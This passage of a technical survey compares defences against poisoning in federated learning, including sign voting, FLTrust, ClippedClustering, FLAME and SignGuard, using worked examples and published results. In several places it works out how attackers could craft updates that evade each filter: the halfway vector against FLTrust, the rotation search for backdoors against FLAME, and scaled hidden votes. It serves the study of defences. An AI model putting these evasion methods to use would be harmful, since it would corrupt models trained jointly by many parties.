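The limit would be 50% in every row against blind attackers. In the top row, which is the worked example, ten colluding attackers among 50 exceed the limit, and with normal noise they would win about 86% of the votes.

Staying below the limit means only that the expected number of correct votes is more than half. For the chance that a particular vote still goes wrong, Mengoli and colleagues derive a bound similar to the one from 2018. With one constant corrected, it is

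P(vote goes wrong) ≤ (p − 1/2) · √(1 − α) / ( S · √M · ((1 − α)p − 1/2) )

The published formula is a quarter of the corrected one and does not follow from the lemma it relies on. Without attackers, the corrected formula reduces to 1/(S√M), the same as the 2018 bound. The mistake does not affect the limit on α. Mengoli and colleagues note that a 2024 analysis by Jin and colleagues leads to the same limit, but that analysis leaves a constant in its failure bound unspecified.

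### Why tolerance falls near convergence

An honest client's accuracy p changes during training. For noise that is symmetric with a single peak, Mengoli and colleagues show that

p ≥ 1/2 + S / (2 · √(4 + S²))

Near convergence, batch noise outweighs the shrinking gradient, as Xie and colleagues found for the median, so S falls towards zero. Honest signs then become nearly random, and the tolerable malicious share also falls towards zero. Mengoli and colleagues acknowledge the problem and mention momentum as a common remedy, but their convergence theorem treats p as given and still requires batches as large as the number of rounds.

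Measurements in the 2018 paper suggest that the decline begins early. Bernstein and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a smaller image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128. By about the 40th pass through the data, S was below 1.15 for every parameter and stayed there. If the noise is normally distributed, p is then below 0.88 even for the parameter with the clearest gradient, so the tolerable share is below 43% for that parameter and lower for the others.

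However, the attackers' gain near convergence is limited. If a fifth of the clients are malicious, they win the vote on a parameter, on average, once its S falls below about 0.32. They then push the parameter away from its best value, which increases its gradient until honest clients start to win again. Training should therefore stall at a distance from the minimum that depends on the noise. Larger batches reduce this distance, since quadrupling the batch size halves the noise.

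Mengoli and colleagues tested the effect of batch size on MNIST with 27 clients, up to 13 of them malicious (48%). With batches of 64, training failed when more than a third of the clients were malicious. With batches of 256, it failed at 48%, and with batches of 512, it succeeded even at 48%.

This agrees with the theory, but the evidence is limited. The researchers ran each setting once, and the runs with the largest batches processed about three times as many examples as those with the smallest. The attackers were also weaker than in the theorem because they did not know the true gradient. They estimated it by a majority vote among themselves and sent the opposite. The researchers tested the exact attack only on a simple artificial function with 1,000 parameters. A phone with a hundred images cannot fill a batch of 512, so the results for batches of 64 are more relevant.

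### What the signs leave out

The vote is immune to scaling because it discards magnitudes, but this also loses the information in honest clients' magnitudes. Bernstein and colleagues give an example in which a client's gradient entry is 50 with probability 0.1 and −1 with probability 0.9. The true gradient is the mean, 0.1 × 50 − 0.9 × 1 = 4.1, but on average nine out of ten clients report a minus sign. Adding clients makes the wrong result more likely. With 50 clients, the expected vote is 45 to 5 for the wrong direction.

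Their guarantees exclude this case by assuming that the noise is symmetric with a single peak. To check this, they plotted the gradients of three randomly chosen parameters at the start of three passes through CIFAR-10, and the distributions were close to that shape. Three parameters are a small sample from a network with millions, and the plots cover only random batches of one dataset. When honest clients hold different kinds of data, a minority with large gradients can lose every vote in this way.

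Replacing a gradient with its signs also changes its direction. The gradient (10, 0.1) points almost entirely along the first parameter, but its sign vector (1, 1) gives both parameters equal weight. The cosine similarity between the two is 0.71, an angle of about 44 degrees. When the entries have similar sizes, as in (3, −4), the cosine similarity is 0.99 and the direction changes little.

The server also discards the margin of each vote. A parameter moves as far when 50 clients split 26 to 24 as when all 50 agree. Close votes are the easiest for an attacker to overturn, and the parameter then takes a full step in the wrong direction. Later rules such as FedSECA use sign votes but keep magnitudes.

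Bernstein and colleagues tested signSGD with majority vote without attackers. On ImageNet, with seven to 15 machines, training took about 25% less time than with ordinary averaging for the same number of passes through the data, and test accuracy was slightly lower. For a language model trained on Wikipedia text, each pass was about three times as fast as with Adam, a widely used optimiser, but improved the model less. After two hours, the two methods had reached similar quality.

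### Weighting the voters

Majority voting gives every client the same influence, even one that has been wrong in most earlier rounds. Park and Lee (2024), in *SignSGD with Federated Defense*, have the server learn how reliable each client is. Their method, signSGD-FD, multiplies a client's vote by the weight

w = ln((1 − e)/e)

where e is the client's error rate, the share of signs it gets wrong. If clients err independently and the server knows their error rates, this weighting gives the most accurate result possible. A client that errs 10% of the time has a weight of 2.2, and one that errs 40% of the time has a weight of 0.41. A client that is wrong half of the time has no weight at all. If it is wrong 60% of the time, its weight is −0.41, so the server reverses its vote and learns as much from it as from an honest client with 40% errors.

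The server does not know the true signs, so it estimates e by counting how often each client disagreed with past majority votes. All clients start with equal weights. In an initial phase, the server pools the disagreements over all parameters. Later, it updates a separate estimate for each parameter.

Flipping every sign is a poor attack on signSGD-FD. Park and Lee prove that their bound on wrong outcomes is then the same as with no attackers, as long as honest clients outnumber attackers. The worst attack in their model flips each sign with probability 1/2, because the attackers' votes then carry no information and the server can use only the honest votes.

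Park and Lee tested signSGD-FD with 15 clients on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes). When up to seven clients flipped all their signs, its accuracy was almost the same as without an attack, while plain majority voting became much less accurate. With nine clients flipping their signs, signSGD-FD failed because the attackers were then a majority and decided the results the server uses to judge each client. When the malicious clients flipped signs at random, both methods could still learn with 12 of the 15 clients malicious, since random votes tend to cancel.

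These results assume that the same clients are malicious throughout, that they flip their signs at a constant rate, and that they see no honest client's data. The theorem also assumes that the estimated weights stay within a fixed factor of the true ones, which means the server must already have learned which clients to trust.

Colluding attackers who know the true signs can prevent the server from learning this. In the earlier example with p = 0.54, 10 attackers among 50 clients win about 86% of the votes under equal weights, so the server assigns them a weight of about 1.8. Honest clients agree with the result only about 51% of the time, which gives them a weight of about 0.02. The reweighting therefore gives the attackers control of the vote, although four out of five clients are honest. This calculation assumes that honest signs are this noisy from the first round. If they were clearer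 early in training, honest clients would win those votes and the server would lower the attackers' weights.

Attackers could avoid early detection by behaving honestly at first. The estimate of e is an average over the whole history, so it responds slowly. A client that disagreed with the result 30% of the time for 1,000 rounds and 70% of the time after that would keep a positive weight for another 1,000 rounds.

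The server also has to recognise clients from one round to the next, which is easy in a consortium of hospitals. But in Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's FEMNIST experiments, the server draws 60 of 3,400 clients each round. Each client then takes part only about once in 57 rounds, so estimates for individual parameters would accumulate very slowly.

### Counting votes without seeing them

Reweighting requires the server to see each client's signs, which carry information about the client's data. Many federated systems use secure aggregation, cryptographic protocols that let the server learn the sum of the updates but no individual update. Krum and most other robust rules cannot run under secure aggregation because they need to compare individual updates. The majority vote needs only the sum of the clients' signs, so it is well suited to secure aggregation.

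The total still reveals more than the server needs. If the signs of 30 clients add up to 30, for example, every client must have voted +1. Joo, Hong and Shin (2026) present a protocol in *TIERSECAGG* that reveals only the majority. They know of one earlier protocol with this aim, Hi-SAFE, which cannot handle clients that drop out or send corrupted data.

TierSecAgg is meant for networks in which groups of devices, such as sensors, report to nearby edge servers, which report to a central cloud. Each device splits its sign into shares using Shamir's secret sharing and sends one to every other device in its group. Anyone with enough shares can recover the sign, but a smaller number reveals nothing about it. Each device adds the shares it holds to get a share of the group's total, without anyone learning the total.

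The devices then have to compute the sign of a total that nobody knows. Joo and colleagues write the majority rule as a polynomial in arithmetic modulo a prime number larger than the group. For three devices and the prime 5, the polynomial works out as

F(x) = 2x³ + 4x (mod 5)

Two plus signs and one minus sign add up to 1, and F(1) = 6, which is 1 modulo 5. Two minus signs and one plus sign add up to −1, which is 4 modulo 5, and F(4) = 144, which is also 4 modulo 5 and so stands for −1.

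Before evaluating the polynomial, the devices prepare shares of a random number a and its powers. They reveal only x − a, which looks random to anyone who does not know a. Each device uses x − a and its prepared shares to compute its share of F(x), and the edge server combines the devices' results into +1 or −1.

Each edge server adds a random mask to its group's vote, which is weighted by group size. The cloud sums the masked votes, and the masks cancel, leaving the weighted total. This hides each group's vote from the cloud unless the total reveals it.

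The protocol computes the same result as an open vote, so it does not change the model's accuracy. Joo and colleagues compared this vote with ordinary federated averaging, using 30 clients in six groups of five. The vote was more accurate on MNIST (96.84% against 95.54%) and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures (82.70% against 79.93%), but less accurate on motion-sensor recordings (89.22% against 93.59%). Clients took five local steps per round under averaging and one under the vote, so the results are not directly comparable.

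Keeping votes private removes much of the saving in communication. In a group of five devices, the smallest usable prime is 7, so each number takes three bits. For each parameter, a device sends four shares to the others and two numbers to the edge server, which takes 18 bits, compared with one bit for an open vote. The preparation adds to this total.

Shamir's method also lets the edge server correct some errors. In a group of six with a privacy threshold of one device, the server can recover the majority if twice the number of corrupted shares plus the number of missing shares is at most three. Joo and colleagues confirmed this limit on the motion data. Accuracy stayed at 92.33% up to the limit, then fell to 90.84% with two corrupted shares and 40.13% with three.

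Correcting corrupted shares does not expose false votes, and the cloud cannot detect when an edge server reports the opposite of its group's vote. A reversed vote changes the weighted total by at most twice the group's weight, so it alters the result only when the total is close to zero. When three of ten edge servers reversed their groups' votes, accuracy on the motion data was 90.06%, compared with 91.63% without an attack.

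Hiding the votes also means that a malicious device can again gain influence by scaling. In an open vote, the server can see that each device sent +1 or −1, but the protocol as specified has no step that checks this for a hidden vote. Suppose four honest devices in a group of five vote +1, +1, +1 and −1, and the fifth is malicious. If it votes −1, the total is +1. If it submits a hidden vote of −3 instead, the total is −1 and the majority flips.

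## FLTrust and ClippedClustering: judging updates by their angle

A majority vote on signs gives every entry of an update equal weight. Cosine similarity also ignores an update's overall length, but it keeps the relative sizes of the entries, so a few large entries can determine the angle. FLTrust measures each update's angle from a direction the server computes on data it trusts, while ClippedClustering measures the angles between the clients' updates.

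### A direction from trusted data

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, have the server collect a small set of clean training examples, typically 100, which they call the root dataset. They give the example of Google, whose employees type on Gboard to produce such data for its word prediction. In every round, the server trains on the root dataset just as a client trains on its own data, and obtains an update g_0. It then does three things with each client's update g_i:

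1. It computes the cosine similarity c_i between g_i and g_0. The client's trust score is c_i if this is positive and zero otherwise.
2. It rescales g_i to the norm of g_0.
3. It averages the rescaled updates, using the trust scores as weights.

In one formula, with max(c, 0) for the trust score, the result is

g = Σ_i max(c_i, 0) · (‖g_0‖ / ‖g_i‖) · g_i / Σ_i max(c_i, 0)

The server uses its own update only as a reference for direction and length, and leaves it out of the average. The server does about as much extra work as one client, and the clients' work doesn't change.

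The inner product of the result with the server's update shows why the rule can survive a malicious majority. If the sums run over the clients with positive cosines,

g · g_0 = ‖g_0‖² · Σ c_i² / Σ c_i

This is always positive, and g is never longer than g_0. Malicious clients cannot make the result point against the server's own update, however many of them there are. Krum and the median do not guarantee this once attackers outnumber honest clients.

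Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on six datasets, with 20% of clients malicious and every client taking part in every round. For most datasets, they gave each client more examples of some classes than of others. On CIFAR-10 without an attack, the model trained with FLTrust misclassified 18% of test images, compared with 16% under plain averaging. An attack designed to defeat the trimmed mean and the median raised the median's error from 25% to 75%, while FLTrust's error rose only to 20%. Backdoor attacks with scaled-up updates succeeded against FLTrust at most 3% of the time on any dataset.

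The FLTrust paper also introduces an adaptive attack, which searches for the malicious updates that push FLTrust's result furthest in the wrong direction. It raised the error on CIFAR-10 to 20% as well. FLTrust stayed close to the accuracy of averaging without an attack with up to 60% malicious clients on CIFAR-10 and up to 40% on motion data from 30 phone users. For MNIST with uneven data, the paper gives the limit as 90% in one passage and "over 40%" in another.

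The researchers removed parts of the rule one at a time on MNIST to see which ones mattered. Without the rescaling, the scaled-up backdoor attack raised the error from 5% to 94%. Without the step that sets negative cosines to zero, every attack they tried raised the error to at least 90%, and it was 28% even with no attacker. Since that step changes nothing when all cosines are positive, some honest updates must have pointed more than 90 degrees away from the server's. FLTrust gives such clients no weight.

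### How much an attacker can gain from the trust score

FLTrust lengthens short updates as well as shortening long ones. Cao and colleagues justify the lengthening with the intuition that short updates more often come from honest clients. The malicious Little Is Enough vector is a counterexample. With z = 0.3, as in the earlier worked example, it is about a third as long as an honest update and closer in angle to the true mean. FLTrust would give it 3.2 times an honest client's trust score and also lengthen it 3.2 times relative to the honest updates, so its influence would be ten times what it has under plain averaging. The published tests include neither this attack nor Min-Max. In a comparison without attackers or with most of the tested attacks, shortening only the long updates worked almost as well as the full rule, with an error of 6% on MNIST compared with 5 or 6%. That version would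 leave the malicious vector short, but its influence would still be about three times what it has under plain averaging because its trust score would still be too high.

A more serious weakness is that the server's update, g_0, is a noisy estimate. If it is as noisy as a client's update in the worked example, its cosine similarity is 0.10 with the true mean and only 0.01 with a typical honest update. An attacker who knew g_0 could send a vector halfway between g_0 and the reversed true mean. Its cosine similarity would be 0.67 with g_0 and −0.67 with the true mean, so it would receive about 67 times the trust score of an honest update. One such attacker among 100 clients would hold 41% of the total weight and make the model move against the true mean.

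Cao and colleagues' adaptive attacker knew g_0 and every honest update, yet did little damage. One reason may be that honest cosines are much larger than 0.01 in real training, especially early on, when the gradient is strong. Another is that the search was weak. For each malicious client, the attack tried 100 random directions in turn, in a space with more than 100,000 dimensions, whereas the halfway vector needs no search. The researchers acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist. An operator who uses FLTrust should still keep the root dataset and the server's updates secret, because the halfway vector requires them.

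The paper also contains a theorem, which promises convergence for any number of malicious clients if the error function is strongly convex and all datasets come from the same distribution. It states that the distance to the best model shrinks each round by the factor

√(1 − μ²/(4L²)) + 24αΔ + 2αL

until it reaches a limit set by the quality of the root dataset. Here α is the learning rate, μ and L are lower and upper bounds on the curvature of the error, and Δ is a sampling error that falls as the root dataset grows. The theorem cannot hold for every α. With a tiny learning rate the model barely moves, but the formula still promises the reduction under the square root. That reduction comes from a standard analysis of gradient descent with α = μ/(2L²). For this value the last term equals μ/L, and the whole factor exceeds 1 even if the root dataset is perfect, so the theorem guarantees nothing.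 The case for FLTrust rests on the experiments and on the positive inner product with g_0.

### When the trusted data are unrepresentative

The operator may not know what a representative root dataset looks like. Google's employees, for example, may type differently from its users. Cao and colleagues tested the effect of an unrepresentative root dataset by drawing a growing share of its 100 examples from a single class. The table gives test errors in percent. With ten classes, an error of 90% is no better than random guessing.

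| Share of root examples from one class | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, adaptive attack | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (representative) | 5 | 6 | 18 | 20 |
| 40% | 6 | 8 | 18 | 27 |
| 60% | 8 | 13 | 21 | 68 |
| 80% | 11 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 100% | 80 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

A moderate bias of 40% does little harm, as the root dataset still has six or seven examples of each of the other classes. At 60% it has four or five, and the adaptive attack succeeds on CIFAR-10, though the model trains well without the attack. At 80% it has about two, and FLTrust fails on CIFAR-10 even with no attacker present. The server's update mostly trains the model to recognise one class, so honest clients whose updates train it to do anything else receive little or no weight.

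On the phone users' motion data, a root dataset with 80% of its examples from one activity gave an error of 7% without an attack and 48% under the adaptive attack, so an operator who tested training only without attackers could miss the danger. Li and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that privacy concerns may prevent the server from having any trusted data.

### Grouping the clients by angle

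Without trusted data, the server can look for a large group of updates that point in similar directions. In 2020, Sattler, Müller and colleagues did this with clustered federated learning, which groups clients by the cosine similarity of their updates. The technique was designed for clients that need different models because their data differ. To defend against poisoning, the server keeps the largest group and discards the rest.

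FoolsGold, which Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh proposed in 2018, makes the opposite assumption, that malicious updates should resemble one another more closely than honest ones. It targets an attacker who creates many fake clients with the same goal. Honest clients have more varied data, so FoolsGold lowers the weight of clients whose updates are too similar. Little Is Enough fits this assumption because all its malicious clients send the same vector. A rule that keeps the largest group of similar updates, by contrast, may accept these copies as its core. However, FoolsGold would also penalise honest clients with nearly identical data, and it cannot detect a lone attacker this way because there is no similar malicious update to compare.

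Li and colleagues noticed that grouping by angle leaves the length of an update unchecked. An attacker can send an honest direction at a hundred times the normal length, join the largest group and make the model overshoot. Their rule, ClippedClustering, adds norm clipping:

1. The server records the norm of every update it has received since training began and takes the median, τ. It shortens every update longer than τ to length τ.
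2. For each pair of updates, it computes the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity and runs from 0 to 2.
3. It starts with every update in a group of its own and repeatedly merges the two groups with the smallest average distance between their members, until two groups remain.
4. It averages the updates in the larger group and adds the result to the model.

Clipping does not change the angles between updates, so it does not affect the grouping. It only limits the damage from a malicious update that ends up in the larger group. The median norm over the whole history adapts to the task without tuning, and a minority of attackers cannot set it. But it reacts slowly when the norms of honest updates shrink, so late in training it may allow longer updates than the current round's median would.

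### Six updates in a plane

To see which updates these rules accept, suppose the model has two parameters and six clients send updates of length 1. Four clients are honest, including one with rare data. Of the two attackers, one reverses the typical direction and the other turns it by 40°, away from the rare-data client's update. The server's own update for FLTrust points in the typical direction, at 0°.

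| Client | Angle | Trust score in FLTrust | ClippedClustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, typical | −10° | 0.98 | kept |
| Honest, typical | 0° | 1.00 | kept |
| Honest, typical | 10° | 0.98 | kept |
| Honest, rare data | 110° | 0 | rejected |
| Malicious, reversed | 180° | 0 | rejected |
| Malicious, slightly turned | −40° | 0.77 | kept |

ClippedClustering merges the three typical clients first, because the distances between them are at most 0.06. The turned update joins them at an average distance of 0.24. The honest client with rare data is at an average distance of 1.47 from this group but only 0.66 from the attacker's reversed update, so those two form the second group. The server keeps the first group's four updates and rejects the other two.

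The average of all four honest updates points at 20°. ClippedClustering's result points at −10°, 30° away. Rejecting the honest client with rare data causes 20° of that error, and accepting the attacker causes the other 10°. FLTrust is about as accurate, with a result at −8°. A plain average of all six updates points at 7°, closer to the honest average than either method, but its length is only 0.40 instead of 0.70 because the reversed update cancels part of the others.

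The same example shows the effect of a badly chosen root dataset. If the trusted data resembled the unusual honest client's data, the server's update would point at 110°. All three typical clients and the turned attacker would then have negative cosines and receive no weight. The reversed attacker, 70° from the server's direction, would receive a quarter of the weight, and the unusual client would receive the rest. The result would point at 126°, more than 90° from the honest average.

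### ClippedClustering by attack and data split

Li and colleagues tested ClippedClustering in the same CIFAR-10 experiments as the median and Krum, with a quarter of the clients malicious. In the uneven split, each client had no examples of some classes. The table gives accuracies in percent for FedSGD, where each client computes one gradient per round, and for federated averaging, where each client takes 50 local steps.

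| Attack | One gradient, even data | One gradient, uneven data | 50 steps, even data | 50 steps, uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.58 | 76.83 | 79.71 | 62.52 |
| Attackers flip the signs of their gradients | 77.94 | 52.37 | 78.01 | 24.31 |
| Honest mean, reversed, half length | 80.34 | 69.53 | 78.80 | 53.31 |
| Honest mean, reversed, 100 times as long | 81.32 | 20.06 | 78.44 | 31.24 |
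| Little Is Enough | 10.00 | 16.84 | 77.73 | 56.51 |
| Wrong labels in the attackers' data | 79.18 | 64.48 | 63.07 | 50.77 |
| Random noise added | 73.89 | 20.28 | 78.82 | 48.55 |

When data was spread evenly across clients, ClippedClustering withstood most of the attacks. Under FedSGD, flipped signs lowered its accuracy by about four points, compared with 25 for plain averaging. The half-length reversal lowered it by about one point, compared with 34 for the median. Clipping was essential against the long updates. Without it, the same grouping fell to 10% accuracy under the reversed mean at 100 times its length, although a reversed update should be the easiest to separate by angle. Presumably the grouping failed in a few rounds, and one accepted update of that size is enough to ruin a model.

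With uneven data, ClippedClustering's accuracy under FedSGD dropped below 21% for three of the six attacks and to 52% for flipped signs. Even without an attack, it was about four points less accurate than plain averaging (76.83% against 81.15%). Step 3 always ends with two groups, so the server discards at least one honest update per round when nobody is attacking. Against the half-length reversal, which hardly affects an average, ClippedClustering was ten points less accurate than no defence. With 50 local steps and even data, wrong labels reduced its accuracy to 63.07%, compared with 69.45% for plain averaging.

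To explain the pattern, Li and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between every pair of honest updates in training without attackers. On even data, updates from 50 local steps pointed in nearly the same direction, because the random differences between batches partly cancel over many steps. Single gradients on even data varied widely, and many pairs had negative cosines. On uneven data, the updates from 50 steps were less similar. A rule that expects honest updates to form one tight group therefore suits federated averaging with similar clients.

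Little Is Enough was the only attack that defeated ClippedClustering on even data, and only with single gradients. It may have worked as in the worked example, where two honest updates have a cosine similarity of 0.01, an honest and a malicious one 0.03, and two malicious copies 1. The server merges the copies first. Most honest updates are then closer to that group than to each other, so the larger group forms around the attackers and an honest client ends up outside it. Without clipping, the same grouping kept an accuracy of 77.48%. Clipping may have made the attack more damaging because it shortens only the honest updates. But Li and colleagues report a single figure for each setting, so chance may also explain some of the difference.

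They then designed an attack against their own rule. The attacker, who knows all honest updates, runs the grouping on them alone and computes the average cosine similarity δ between the two honest groups. The malicious clients all send the same vector, at the clipping length τ. Its cosine similarity with the centre of the larger group is just above δ, and within that limit it points as far as possible from the honest average. The malicious vector is then closer to the larger group than the smaller honest group is, so the server merges the attackers into the larger group.

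In the example with six updates, the smaller honest group is the client with rare data, and its average cosine similarity with the three typical clients is −0.34. An attacker can therefore send an update 109 degrees from the typical direction, which works against it, and ClippedClustering will still accept that update and reject the honest client. So unusual honest clients risk being rejected, and their presence also widens the range of directions an attacker can use.

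The experiments support this. With single gradients and even data, ClippedClustering withstood the attack when up to 15% of clients were malicious, but with uneven data, training diverged at 15%. With 50 local steps, MNIST training on even data converged at every malicious share tested, while training on uneven data again failed above 15%. Divergence did not always reduce accuracy. In one MNIST run, the error function grew to the top of the plotted range, 100,000, while the model still classified 92% of images correctly, because accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest score.

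### Rotating an update just far enough

*A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) later applied the same idea to backdoors, targeting five recent rules. Of these, only FLAME, a 2022 backdoor defence that resembles ClippedClustering, filters by angle. It clips every update to the round's median norm, groups the updates by cosine distance and averages one group. But its clustering method, HDBSCAN, looks for dense regions and does not force every update into a group. FLAME also requires the accepted group to contain more than half of the clients, so a malicious minority can't form a group of its own.

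The attackers begin with an update p that would plant the backdoor and a reference b, the average of some honest updates. They turn p towards b by computing

u = p + γ · (b − p)

and rescale u to the length of p. With γ = 0 the update is the original backdoor, and with γ = 1 it has the direction of the honest reference. The attackers want the smallest γ that still passes the filter. They find it by a search that halves its step each time. The condition is that the malicious update's greatest cosine distance from any honest update must not exceed the greatest cosine distance between two honest ones. This is the Min-Max limit with angles in place of Euclidean distances. A separate step keeps the norm below FLAME's clipping bound.

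Yang and colleagues also tested attackers who know neither the aggregation rule nor the honest updates. These attackers use the Euclidean version of the limit and estimate the honest updates from their own clean data. The researchers compared these attacks with an older one that splits the backdoor's trigger, a pattern added to the image, among several malicious clients. The table gives the percentage of images with the trigger on which the backdoor worked under FLAME. The CIFAR-10 data were split evenly, and the FEMNIST data were uneven.

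| Malicious clients | CIFAR-10, split trigger | CIFAR-10, full knowledge | CIFAR-10, least knowledge | FEMNIST, split trigger | FEMNIST, full knowledge | FEMNIST, least knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3 | 65 | 48 | 20 | 64 | 51 |
| 5% | 13 | 75 | 50 | 19 | 89 | 74 |
| 10% | 18 | 79 | 54 | 31 | 92 | 82 |
| 20% | 27 | 79 | 63 | 43 | 93 | 86 |

Accuracy on ordinary images stayed within four points of its level without an attack, so an operator who watched only accuracy would have had little reason to suspect one. With only 2% of clients malicious, even the least informed attackers succeeded about half of the time. With 5% or more, the attack worked better on FEMNIST than on CIFAR-10. The condition on γ implies this, because the attacker can keep more of the backdoor when honest updates differ more.

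The other defenses the framework attacks rely on distance, history or length. In one, clients send their momentum and the server averages the set of updates that lie closest together. Under this rule, the backdoor worked on 14% of marked CIFAR-10 images when 5% of clients were malicious, but on 81% when 20% were. FLDetector predicts each client's next update from earlier rounds and flags those that deviate. With 10% of clients malicious, the backdoor still worked on 72% of images.

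Yang and colleagues tested a simple form of centred clipping that only limits an update's norm. Their attack adds a large multiple of reversed signs to an honest update and keeps the norm just under the bound. With a bound of 10, attackers controlling a tenth of the clients reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy from 66% to 11%. With a bound of 1, the model reached only 40% even without an attack, and the same share of attackers reduced that to 12% by aiming for a norm of 1,000 and letting the server clip their updates.

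The paper therefore shows that one angle-based rule fails against an attack designed for it. It also lists FLTrust among the defences that Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's attacks had already broken, but reports no test of FLTrust. The rotation attack would not work unchanged against FLTrust, because FLTrust compares updates with the server's direction and not with one another. FLTrust always accepts updates within 90 degrees of g_0, so an honest client with unusual data does not widen the accepted range.

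### Comparing entries, or comparing in fewer dimensions

*H+* (Zuo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) is one of two later defences that do not simply compare the angles between whole updates. Zuo, Fan and colleagues argue that cosine similarity is slow to compute for large models and tends towards zero in high dimensions, where it may no longer identify honest clients. The first point is fair, but the second needs qualifying because the random variation in cosine similarity also shrinks in high dimensions. For two unrelated vectors with a million entries, this variation is about 0.001, so a similarity of 0.01 would still be a clear signal.

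H+ replaces the cosine with a comparison entry by entry. For a reference vector x and a client's update y, both with p entries, the similarity is

H(x, y) = (1/p) · Σ_i |x_i| / (|y_i − x_i| + |x_i|)

The similarity equals 1 when the vectors are identical. The server computes it on r randomly selected entries, then subtracts a penalty if the norm of the selection is very large or very small. It keeps the clients with the highest scores, repeats the procedure K times with new selections, and averages only the clients that it kept every time. The reference can come from a trusted dataset or from clients known to be honest. If neither exists, the server uses the result of another robust rule, such as the median, and H+ adds a further filter.

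Unlike cosine similarity, H depends on length, which is a problem when honest updates are noisy. A vector of zeros scores 1/2, and the reference reversed at a tenth of its length scores 0.48. If the reference is the true mean from the worked example, an honest update scores only about 0.20, because its random deviations are ten times as large as the mean's entries. The Little Is Enough vector with z = 0.3 scores 0.25. Without the penalty, H+ would rank all three above an honest client. The penalty on short vectors can correct this, but only if the operator has set its two constants well. Requiring a client to succeed in every repetition also excludes some honest clients. One that succeeds in 90% of independent draws would pass all of ten draws only 35% of the time.

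Zuo and colleagues report large gains from H+ against attackers who send random Gaussian values. On CIFAR-100 with a fifth of the clients malicious, H+ raised the median's best accuracy from 49.0% to 55.1% in one data split and from 22.8% to 54.2% in another. On CIFAR-10, it raised Krum's accuracy from 49.9% to 67.8% but left the median's at 68%. These gains are weak evidence of resistance to updates of normal size, because random values are easier to defend against than a vector that an attacker has fitted to the spread of honest updates. The gains may come mostly from H+ averaging many honest clients, whereas Krum adopts a single update.

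*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses attackers who behave honestly in some rounds and attack in others. A rule that always splits clients into two groups rejects honest clients when no one attacks, and it may keep the attackers' group when they are the majority. EnCAgg needs no trusted data, but the server must know at least two clients that are certainly honest. A consortium of hospitals might be able to vouch for two members, but the operator of a phone keyboard would have to run some devices itself.

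The server first uses principal component analysis to reduce each update to two numbers, its coordinates along the two directions in which the updates differ most. It then groups updates that lie close together in this plane, using a radius based on the distance between two of the known honest clients. The server treats the group that fits the known clients as honest and sets the isolated updates aside to check again.

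A small generator network then produces artificial points along the edge of the honest group. When the server repeats the grouping with these points included, they can link the group to honest clients just outside it. The server averages only the real updates in the enlarged group, in all their dimensions. This is meant to include honest clients with rare data, but the artificial points can equally link the group to a malicious update just outside it. Zhang and colleagues report better accuracy than competing defences on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and MIND, a news recommendation dataset, with both low and high shares of malicious clients.

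The projection relies on the observation that malicious updates usually differ more from honest updates than honest updates differ from each other. Attacks that stay inside the honest spread are designed to break that assumption. In the worked example, 10 of the 50 clients are malicious. Each honest client deviates randomly in its own direction, and the attackers' shared shift must produce more variance than these deviations to be among the top two directions. By a rough calculation, this requires z to be above about 0.32, but the median-based formula for Little Is Enough gives 0.25. At that value, the server would project the updates onto two directions in which honest clients happen to differ, and the malicious copies would lie near the middle of the honest group.

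## SignGuard: clustering clients by their shares of positive and negative signs

Xu and colleagues built SignGuard on the observation that the malicious updates in Little Is Enough contain unusually few positive entries. The server counts the positive, zero and negative entries in each update, groups clients with similar counts, and rejects those outside the largest group. SignGuard needs no trusted data, record of earlier rounds or estimate of the number of malicious clients, as long as they are a minority.

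### How the filter works

In each round, the server takes four steps:

1. It computes the norm of every update and the median of these norms, M. Updates with norms between 0.1M and 3M go into a first set.
2. It picks 10% of the parameters at random, the same ones for every client, and works out what share of each update's entries there are positive, zero and negative.
3. It groups the clients by these three shares with Mean-Shift, a clustering algorithm. The largest cluster is the second set.
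4. It takes the updates that are in both sets, shortens those longer than M to length M, and averages them.

If S is the set of accepted clients, the result is

g = (1/|S|) · Σ_{i in S} g_i · min(1, M/‖g_i‖)

As in ClippedClustering, a minority of attackers cannot control the median norm. Xu and colleagues chose a loose lower limit because they expect short updates to do little harm. The upper limit mainly saves work, since an update of length 2.9M that passes both filters still counts only as an update of length M.

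Mean-Shift finds the number of clusters by itself. It moves each client's point to the average of all points within a given radius of it and repeats this until the points stop moving. Clients whose points end up in the same place form a cluster. Suppose four honest clients have 47, 48, 49 and 50% positive entries, two attackers using Little Is Enough have 20%, and no entries are zero. With a radius of five percentage points, the honest clients' points all move to 48.5% while the attackers' points stay at 20%, and the server keeps the four honest clients.

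SignGuard's random sample of parameters has nearly the same shares of positive and negative signs as the full update. The sample therefore reveals little about local differences between updates, even though Xu and colleagues chose random sampling because counts over the whole model miss those differences. For ResNet-18, the largest network in their experiments, with about 11 million parameters, the share of positive signs in a sample of a tenth of the parameters has a standard error of about 0.05 percentage points. Sampling saves computation, but an attacker who matches the overall counts does not need to know which parameters the server will pick.

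### Reversed updates, and the variants with cosine or distance

Reversing an update swaps its shares of positive and negative signs. Suppose the two attackers in the example train honestly, obtain updates with 48 and 49% positive entries, and then flip every sign, which changes the shares to 52 and 51%. The shares of all six clients then differ by less than five percentage points, so the clients form one cluster and the server accepts all six updates. If honest clients had about 40% positive entries, the reversed updates would have about 60% and would stand out.

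For this situation, Xu and colleagues offer two variants. SignGuard-Sim adds each update's cosine similarity to a correct gradient to the numbers that the server clusters, and SignGuard-Dist adds the Euclidean distance instead. Since the server does not have a correct gradient, it compares each update with all the others and takes the median result. Comparing each update with the previous round's average instead takes less computation.

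In the earlier worked example, an honest update has a median cosine similarity of 0.01 with the others, and a reversed one has −0.01. In a model with a million parameters, this difference is large enough to tell them apart. Distance is a weaker signal, since reversed updates are only about 1% farther from honest updates than honest updates are from each other.

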